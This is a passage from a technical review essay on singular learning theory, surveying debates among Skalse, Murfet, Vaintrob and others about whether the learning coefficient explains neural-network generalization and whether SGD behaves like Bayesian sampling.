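The bias toward simple functions isn't enough without the data. There may be 2⁵⁰ functions with a complexity of 50 bits, and although each has a tiny prior probability, their combined prior probability isn't tiny. Suppose the true function has a complexity of 20 bits and there are 100 yes-or-no training labels. A complicated function whose outputs look random matches all the labels with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The complicated functions that match all the labels then have a combined prior probability of at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, compared with 2⁻²⁰ for the true function.

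Skalse argued that the map matters most, since changing a network's architecture, and with it the map, often affects generalization a lot, while changing the optimizer usually affects it little. He agreed that low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, but argued that if you have to add that as an assumption, you can explain generalization directly from the map, without the algebraic geometry.

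One commenter thought this explanation had the same gap as the one it was meant to replace. You can describe a function by first describing the map and then saying which region of parameter space computes the function. If the region takes up a fraction v of the space, this second step needs about log₂(1/v) bits. The function's complexity can't exceed the length of this description, so

v ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant)

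The constant depends on the map and is small if the map is simple, so a simple map cannot give much weight to complicated functions. This applies to polynomials as well as neural networks, yet polynomials often generalize badly.

On this argument, a good map differs from a bad one by underweighting fewer simple functions. The inequality sets a maximum for each function's weight but no minimum, so even a map that is short to describe can give a simple function little weight. Skalse's polynomial machine has such a map, which gives the constant 1 much less weight than x⁴. Neural networks also underweight some simple functions, such as those that need a loop. This leads back to question (ii), which is why they seem to underweight fewer useful ones than other models do.

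The commenter concluded that neither side had answered it, and this seems right. Skalse's formula for P(f) summarizes what researchers have observed about several kinds of network. It accounts for generalization from limited data more directly than λ does, but the formula itself needs explaining. Skalse partly conceded this, saying that the evidence fits many measures of complexity and doesn't establish which one networks follow. Foré added that studying how parameters map to functions in a singular model is arguably singular learning theory anyway.

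Another participant, evidently Dmitry Vaintrob, doubted that the two accounts separate so cleanly. If you ask how much probability you give up for each improvement in the loss, you arrive at the learning coefficient or something close to it. He thought that learning should be understood through the loss landscape and the weights, and that both camps relied too much on rival theories and too little on experiments with small networks. Skalse denied that the landscape is enough without assumptions about the map. The two machines a + (1 + b³)x⁴ and (1 + a³) + bx⁴ support his point, because their landscapes can have the same local shape around the favored solution even though the functions at that point are different.

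Skalse also objected to the theory's reliance on infinite data and smooth losses, but he thought it might well explain sudden changes in training, such as grokking, which would be hard to study using the map.

### The question returns in 2026

The belief that the theory had solved the puzzle persisted after this exchange. In April 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is possible and named it learning mechanics. A LessWrong reviewer doubted the stronger forms of this claim. A few days later, the reviewer softened the verdict in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, but still called a theory of why SGD on overparameterized networks generalizes "far from established".

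A reader was surprised by this, having thought that singular learning theory already explained that part. The reader wrote that simpler hypotheses need fewer parameters, so they occupy more volume and SGD finds them first. Skalse had criticized nearly the same argument in 2023.

Murfet, who evidently wrote the main reply, again said that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. It gives a framework in which very large Bayesian models don't have to generalize poorly. He thought this would have saved earlier theorists years of confusion, but showing that good generalization is possible doesn't explain why it happens. Another commenter, Lucius, described the gap in terms of the prior, saying the theory shows that neural networks strongly favor some solutions over others but doesn't show that they favor good ones.

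A third participant in the discussion under *Maybe I was too harsh* wanted to discard most of the account. This critic thought it obvious that simple functions have more prior probability whenever a Bayesian network generalizes well, but hard to explain whether that comes from smaller weights, greater volume or both. The critic recommended starting on that question from scratch. The weights that compute a given function are also usually spread widely through parameter space, so the geometry around one of them may be a poor guide to the function's total prior probability.

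The defense was that the theory also applies to finite data. Its formulas are approximations that improve as n grows, like many others in physics and statistics, and only experiments can show when they are good enough. The critic replied that one could also work out some cases on paper, and guessed that networks usually start to generalize correctly before the terms with λ outweigh those the formula treats as smaller. If this is right, λ describes how functions compare only once the simple ones already dominate.

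Skalse's example is a very small case of the kind the critic had in mind. At n = 1, log n is zero, so the formula doesn't distinguish between the two functions, yet the machine already favors x⁴ over the constant by 51 to 1. It is unknown whether large networks behave similarly. The critic claimed that a generalization result for some Bayesian networks could probably be proved without using local geometry, but described the result as unfinished and unpublished.

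*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes the related argument that, although Watanabe's theory is rigorous within a certain regime, real networks have too many dimensions and too little data for it to apply to them directly. It presents the field's successful experiments as evidence for a broader approach to learning borrowed from thermodynamics.

*Maybe I was too harsh* also revises its author's advice to newcomers who like mathematics. The old answer included "Maybe Singular Learning Theory?" The new one starts with mean field theory and tensor programs, which study networks as their layers become infinitely wide. That work has produced a method for tuning a small network and reusing the settings in a larger one, which the post describes as perhaps the clearest practical success of deep learning theory. It doesn't answer question (ii) either, and the author says it leaves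 the puzzle raised by Zhang and colleagues unsolved.

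## What does the algebraic geometry add, and does it describe trained networks?

Even if singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize, its geometry might describe how they learn. Some critics doubted this because they thought simple counting would work just as well. Others distrusted the theory's assumption of unlimited data, or pointed out that engineers train networks with SGD, not Bayesian sampling.

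### Counting parameter settings

*My impression of singular learning theory*, a post from 2023, restates the theory without any geometry. A computer stores each parameter with finite precision, so a network has a finite number of possible settings. The complexity of a function f is then, in effect,

c(f) = −log(share of all settings that compute f)

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, where a and b can each be −1, 0 or 1. Five of the nine settings give an output of zero, two leave the input unchanged and two reverse its sign. The zero function has a complexity of 0.85 bits, and each of the other two functions has a complexity of 2.17 bits.

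The post assumes that SGD, if it runs long enough, visits each setting with probability proportional to e^(−βL), where L is the loss and β depends on the learning rate. It then ends at f with probability proportional to

e^(−βL(f) − c(f))

A function can therefore be favored because it is accurate or because many parameter settings compute it. The author expected c(f) to be close to Kolmogorov complexity, partly because a flexible network can compute a simple function with a few of its parameters and leave the rest free to vary. The author claimed no expertise and asked what the full theory adds.

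One commenter answered that none of this was specific to singular learning theory. The idea that many settings give the same function, with a bias toward simple functions, goes back to the 1990s. Another pointed out that the volume definition of the learning coefficient λ is essentially the same count and needs only calculus. Algebraic geometry is used to compute λ. This commenter thought c(f) would be even harder to compute, because it depends on how the computer rounds numbers.

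A third commenter looked for a case where the two accounts differ, and chose the function θ₁θ₂x with the cross-shaped loss θ₁²θ₂². Every point on the cross computes the zero function, so counting settings per function can't favor one point over another. The commenter said the full theory favors the crossing. The author replied that counting also favors the crossing if you round the functions as well. Near the crossing, many settings that are not exactly on the cross round to the zero function. The author estimated that a small disc of radius √η around the crossing, where η is the rounding step, contains almost all such settings.

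That estimate leaves out a logarithm. If both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the disc contains about 18% of the settings at η = 0.001 and about 10% at η = 0.000001, so its share shrinks as the rounding gets finer. The crossing has only a weak advantage, because λ is 1/2 everywhere on the cross and only the multiplicity m is higher at the center.

The author also asked why it matters which setting training reaches if they all compute the same function. The commenter answered that training stops early. The setting (0.1, 1) computes 0.1x, while (0.1, 0.1) computes 0.01x, so an unfinished run does better near the crossing. This is a fair reason to care, provided that SGD moves toward the crossing.

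### What the geometry computes

A count at one level of precision gives a single number, and the learning coefficient is the rate at which that number grows as more data tightens the tolerance on the loss.

On a fixed grid, this growth eventually stops. With a loss of x² and a spacing of 0.001, the settings next to the best one have a loss of one millionth. After several million samples, the posterior is concentrated on the best setting, and more data add nothing to the complexity penalty. *My impression of singular learning theory* accepts this difference but finds no prediction about neural networks that depends on it. It notes that engineers had been moving to less precise numbers, and doubts that this made generalization worse. This is a good argument that networks don't need infinitely fine geometry, but it doesn't show that λ is useless at coarser scales, where the grid is too fine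 to matter.

Finding the volume exponent is the hard part, and algebraic geometry helps in a way that counting directions cannot. If a loss with d parameters rises quadratically in r directions, the next possible power in the other directions is the fourth, because a loss can't rise with the cube of the distance on both sides of a minimum. If the loss rises with the fourth power in all of those directions, the exponent is r/2 + (d−r)/4. One suggested shortcut assumed a cubic rise instead, which gives r/2 + (d−r)/3.

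The corrected shortcut gives the right λ of 1/2 for the cross, but for Watanabe's three-parameter network with loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, it gives 1 instead of the true value of 3/4. At a million samples, this error of 1/4 changes the estimated posterior weight by a factor of about 32. Resolution of singularities gives the correct λ in such cases.

### The limit of unlimited data

Skalse objected that generalization with unlimited data isn't mysterious, because classical theory already guarantees that any learner with a finite VC dimension will come close to its best possible error if it finds the best fit to enough data. When a reader replied that the classical bounds are very loose, Skalse explained that he meant only the case where there is enough data to outweigh a learner's inductive bias.

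Even in that case, Watanabe's law adds the actual rate at which a Bayesian learner's average error falls, λ/n, where the classical theorem gives an upper limit for the worst case. But that rate is useful only if real datasets are large enough for the law to hold.

Skalse also doubted Hoogland's 2023 claim to a reader that if singularities determine generalization, researchers would have to understand only a few isolated points of the loss landscape. Skalse answered with the loss function min(|x|, |y|). Its best parameters form a cross too, but a random walk on this landscape would spend most of its time away from the center of the cross.

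One can check this by measuring how much of the nearly optimal area lies close to the crossing. The following figures are this reference's own calculation. Let x and y lie between −1 and 1, and let the small square be the region where both are within 0.1 of zero. For Skalse's loss, the small square's share of the area with loss below t is (0.2 − t)/(2 − t), which tends to 10% as t approaches zero. The small square also contains 10% of the length of the cross, so the crossing gets no extra weight.

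The loss x²y² is analytic, so Watanabe's theorems apply to it. With s = √t and s no larger than 0.01, the share is

(1 + log(0.01/s)) / (1 + log(1/s))

| Tolerance t | Share near the crossing, Skalse's loss | Share near the crossing, x²y² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10% | 18% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 42% |
| 10⁻¹² | 10% | 69% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10% | 81% |

Under the analytic loss, the crossing comes to dominate as t shrinks, but only slowly. It has half of the area when t is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to roughly 14 million samples. It has 90% only when t is about 10⁻³⁹, and no dataset will ever have 10³⁹ samples. Skalse was therefore right that the result depends on the exact shape of the loss. Even where the theorem holds, a singular point may dominate only at sample sizes that are impossible to reach.

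A singular point's advantage over its surroundings grows much faster with more data if it has a lower λ, not just a higher m. If its λ is lower by 1/2, every hundredfold increase in data multiplies its odds by about ten.

Murfet replied to Skalse that experiments, not theory, have to settle whether the limit is a good guide. He had been pleasantly surprised by how well the free energy formula worked with few samples in the toy model of superposition, and considered it an open question whether it would work as well in language models.

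The smaller terms in the free energy formula are a reason for caution. On AXRP, Filan pointed out that networks with large random starting weights tend to stay near their starting point and learn few new features, while networks with small starting weights learn in stages. If the starting distribution plays the role of the prior, it affects only the formula's constant term, which becomes negligible as n grows. Murfet had not thought about the question before, but he speculated that the constant term could account for such effects over a large range of n, perhaps including the range used in experiments.

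Murfet was also unsure about the log log n term. In deep linear networks, the multiplicity rises and falls by larger and larger amounts as layers are added, and he said he had no clear idea why.

### Corners in ReLU networks

Watanabe's theorems require an analytic loss, and a ReLU isn't analytic because it has a corner at zero. Hoogland listed this among the weak objections in his January 2023 post, and he told a reader that people use swishes anyway, which are smooth relatives of the ReLU. Skalse wasn't very worried either, since an analytic function can approximate a ReLU as closely as you like. He expected trouble only when the approximation is combined with the limit of unlimited data.

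*My impression of singular learning theory* expresses more concern. An analytic function's values in one small region determine its values everywhere. An approximation can be close in value at every point and still behave quite differently at a singularity.

The problem arises with a single neuron that computes a · max(0, x + c) for inputs x between −1 and 1, when the correct output is always zero. If c is below −1, the neuron outputs zero for every input, whatever the value of a. A whole region of the parameter space therefore has zero error. The volume of this region does not shrink as the tolerance tightens, so λ is 0.

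With a swish instead of a ReLU, the neuron is never completely off, however sharp the swish is. A perfect fit therefore requires a = 0, and λ is 1/2. The two networks behave almost identically until n is very large, but their learning coefficients differ. So a limiting result for swish networks doesn't carry over to ReLU networks just because the swish closely approximates the ReLU. The difference matters much less for estimating how much parameter volume is nearly optimal for a given amount of data, because that volume is almost the same for both networks.

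### Singularities that are only approximate

Dmitry Vaintrob made a broader version of this objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that Watanabe's formula becomes correct for any fixed network once n is large enough. But the formula uses the singularities of the population loss, and almost any small change to a loss function removes its singularities. If a network solves its task only approximately, he expects its λ in the limit to be close to that of a regular model, apart from small reductions due to its architecture's symmetries.

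For example, the loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4. If you add 0.001w², the quadratic term is larger than w⁴ close to zero, and λ becomes 1/2. But with far fewer than a million samples, the posterior is too wide for the added term to matter and behaves as if λ were still 1/4. The singular behavior therefore occurs at moderate sample sizes and disappears in the limit that the theorem describes.

Vaintrob's other concern is that in a network with very many parameters, the formula's error at finite n could be enormous. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to guarantee the formula grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. For realistic models, he called the argument that the theory is mathematically correct "true but boring". He acknowledged that physical systems often follow a limiting law long before the worst-case bound guarantees it, so he looked at two examples.

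The first is a network trained on squared error to do modular addition. A paper Vaintrob cites analyzes it with mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the interactions among many parts with their average effect. In this analysis, each neuron's incoming weights behave like a random draw from one fixed distribution, and the network gets approximately correct answers because the neurons' errors average out. To a first approximation, the free energy is a sum of equal contributions from the neurons, rather than being determined by a basin around a singularity. He says experiments confirm the analysis's predictions, including one for the estimated learning coefficient λ̂.

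He also notes that the predicted value isn't a rational number, as Watanabe's λ must be. This alone doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only in the limit of infinite n. But the mean-field prediction holds as long as n is below some exponential function of the number of neurons, which suggests that the limit is irrelevant to any network of this kind that people will train.

His second example is a network of two matrices that learns to reproduce a target matrix. Its behavior depends on the target's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space in different directions. Singular learning theory gives a good approximation when some of these values are exactly zero and n is much larger than 1/s² for the smallest nonzero value s. Vaintrob reports that in the weight matrices of real networks, most singular values roughly follow a power law

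sᵢ = i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5

With α = 0.4, the hundredth value is 0.1585 and the next is 0.1579. Treating the first hundred values as nonzero and the rest as zero would require an n far above 39.8 and far below 40.1, which is impossible. Moving the cutoff doesn't help because the values have no gap in that range. Vaintrob says that the approximation gets even the power law of the free energy wrong.

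He considers the matrix example particularly damning, but he left out most of the mathematics and promised a fuller version later. He also says the theory might be rescued if the values that don't follow the power law matter most, or if factoring a matrix is a poor model of learning in general. The lack of a gap is a serious problem for anyone who wants to divide a real network's directions into free and constrained ones. It is still unclear from two such simple cases how much this matters in a full language model.

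Vaintrob had evidently been more optimistic in 2023. He wrote in a comment on Skalse's post that realistic networks are trained on enough data to reveal approximate singularities, and that people underestimated a separate problem, the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling.

### Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?

Skalse, the theory's best-known critic, did not think it a significant problem that engineers use SGD, because he considered SGD empirically quite similar to Bayesian sampling. His own explanation of generalization relied on that similarity. Murfet, the theory's main advocate, was more worried and thought the gap between SGD and Bayesian sampling was probably larger than Skalse did.

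Vaintrob thought so because networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize the examples, even when a general solution is available. Skalse replied that memorizing solutions have some posterior weight, so a Bayesian sampler would occasionally find them too. He asked whether SGD finds them more often than the theory predicts.

A rough calculation shows that even rare memorization could rule out the idea that SGD samples from the posterior. A memorizing solution gets 1% of the posterior weight if its free energy is about 4.6 higher than that of the general solution. Suppose that both fit the data equally well but the memorizing solution's λ is higher by 10. At 1,000 samples, its free energy is higher by 10 · log 1,000, or about 69, and it gets about 10⁻³⁰ of the weight. If SGD then memorized in even one run out of a hundred, it could not be sampling from the posterior. Nobody in the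 discussion had the measurements to tell whether this happens.

*My impression of singular learning theory* argues for the similarity by treating SGD as downhill motion plus random noise of constant strength. Under that assumption, SGD follows Langevin dynamics, and its long-run distribution is proportional to e^(−βL), the same form as the posterior. When a reader asked for a derivation, the author conceded that a rigorous one would be difficult because the noise may vary from place to place, but expected the variation to be negligible in practice. Another reader replied with a paper suggesting that the variation is not negligible.

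Noise that varies from place to place changes where SGD spends its time. Along a valley of constant loss, a random walker stays longest where its steps are smallest. If the valley has two halves of equal width and the noise variance is four times as large in one half, the walker spends 80% of its time in the other. A posterior with a uniform prior would give the two halves equal weight.

In the most extreme case, which is common in practice, a network trained with squared error fits every training example exactly. The gradient is then zero for every batch, so the noise vanishes and SGD stops at one point on the valley floor without exploring the rest. To describe its behavior, you need to know how it reached that point.

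One participant tested the Langevin picture by using it to predict the best learning rate for a language model. Setting β so that SGD samples from the full posterior gives

learning rate ≈ 2 × parameters × batch size / training tokens

The participant called this "a pretty bad prediction". For a model with a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens in batches of a million, the predicted learning rate is 100,000, while practitioners use rates far below 1. The participant guessed that a smaller rate pushes training toward the lowest loss, which may be all that engineers need. In that case SGD would be much "colder" than the posterior, and complexity would influence it much less.

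Hoogland expressed a similar doubt to a reader in 2023. He said that singular learning theory averages over all of parameter space, whereas training follows one path through it, and SGD doesn't explore enough of that space to guarantee that the two agree. He thought the formulas for SGD might look different but would probably still involve singularities.

Murfet suggested on AXRP that the comparison between SGD and the Bayesian posterior is more plausible for some choices than for others. When two solutions are far apart, which one SGD reaches depends on its whole path, and the posterior may be a poor guide. But a network partway through training may have two nearby ways to improve, one simpler and the other more accurate. Researchers can calculate which one has the higher posterior probability and check whether SGD moves towards it. He thought SGD had matched the posterior in the toy model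 of superposition, although the results described earlier were more mixed. He did not expect anyone to settle the general relation between SGD and the posterior soon.

### The learning coefficient as a measurement

Murfet's main answer to this problem was that much of the experimental work doesn't need the link. He told AXRP that the local learning coefficient has a sensible meaning of its own, because it describes how the loss responds when you perturb a network's weights. This is true whatever method trained the network. He expected the lack of a proof to seem "a little bit academic" if estimates of the coefficient keep changing at the same times as structures that researchers can identify by other methods.

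This still leaves the problem of estimating λ. Murfet was at first extremely pessimistic about measuring it in a large network, because he doubted that anyone would ever be able to model the posterior accurately. He now sees a possible way around this, since λ may depend on robust features of the posterior that even a crude sampler can pick up. The accurate estimates for deep linear networks surprised him and support this idea, though he warned that those networks are less degenerate than ordinary ones in some important ways.

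Vaintrob also values the measurements. In physics terms, λ̂ is a heat capacity, which describes how a system's average energy changes with temperature, whether or not there is a singularity nearby. He praised several experiments by Timaeus and others on these grounds, along with his own work with Nina Panickssery, which used λ̂ to compare networks that generalize with networks that memorize. He would prefer researchers to describe such results in thermodynamic terms and to stop assuming that singularities explain them.

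One could test that assumption by repeating the estimate at different temperatures. Near an exact singularity, λ̂ should settle at a constant as the temperature falls. For the loss w⁴ + 0.001w², it would stay near 1/4 for a while and then drift up to 1/2. Vaintrob says that in the cases that interest him, λ̂ does not settle as the theory predicts, but his post doesn't include the data.

Treating λ̂ as a measurement also means that researchers can no longer use Watanabe's theorems to infer what it implies. A low λ̂ still means that many small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, but it doesn't imply that the network will have a low error on new data or that SGD was likely to find those weights. The 2025 argument by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues about simpler, misaligned solutions depends on SGD being likely to find solutions with low λ. Anyone who wants to use λ to predict which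 values a model will learn therefore still has to show that SGD tends to find the solutions to which the posterior gives high probability.
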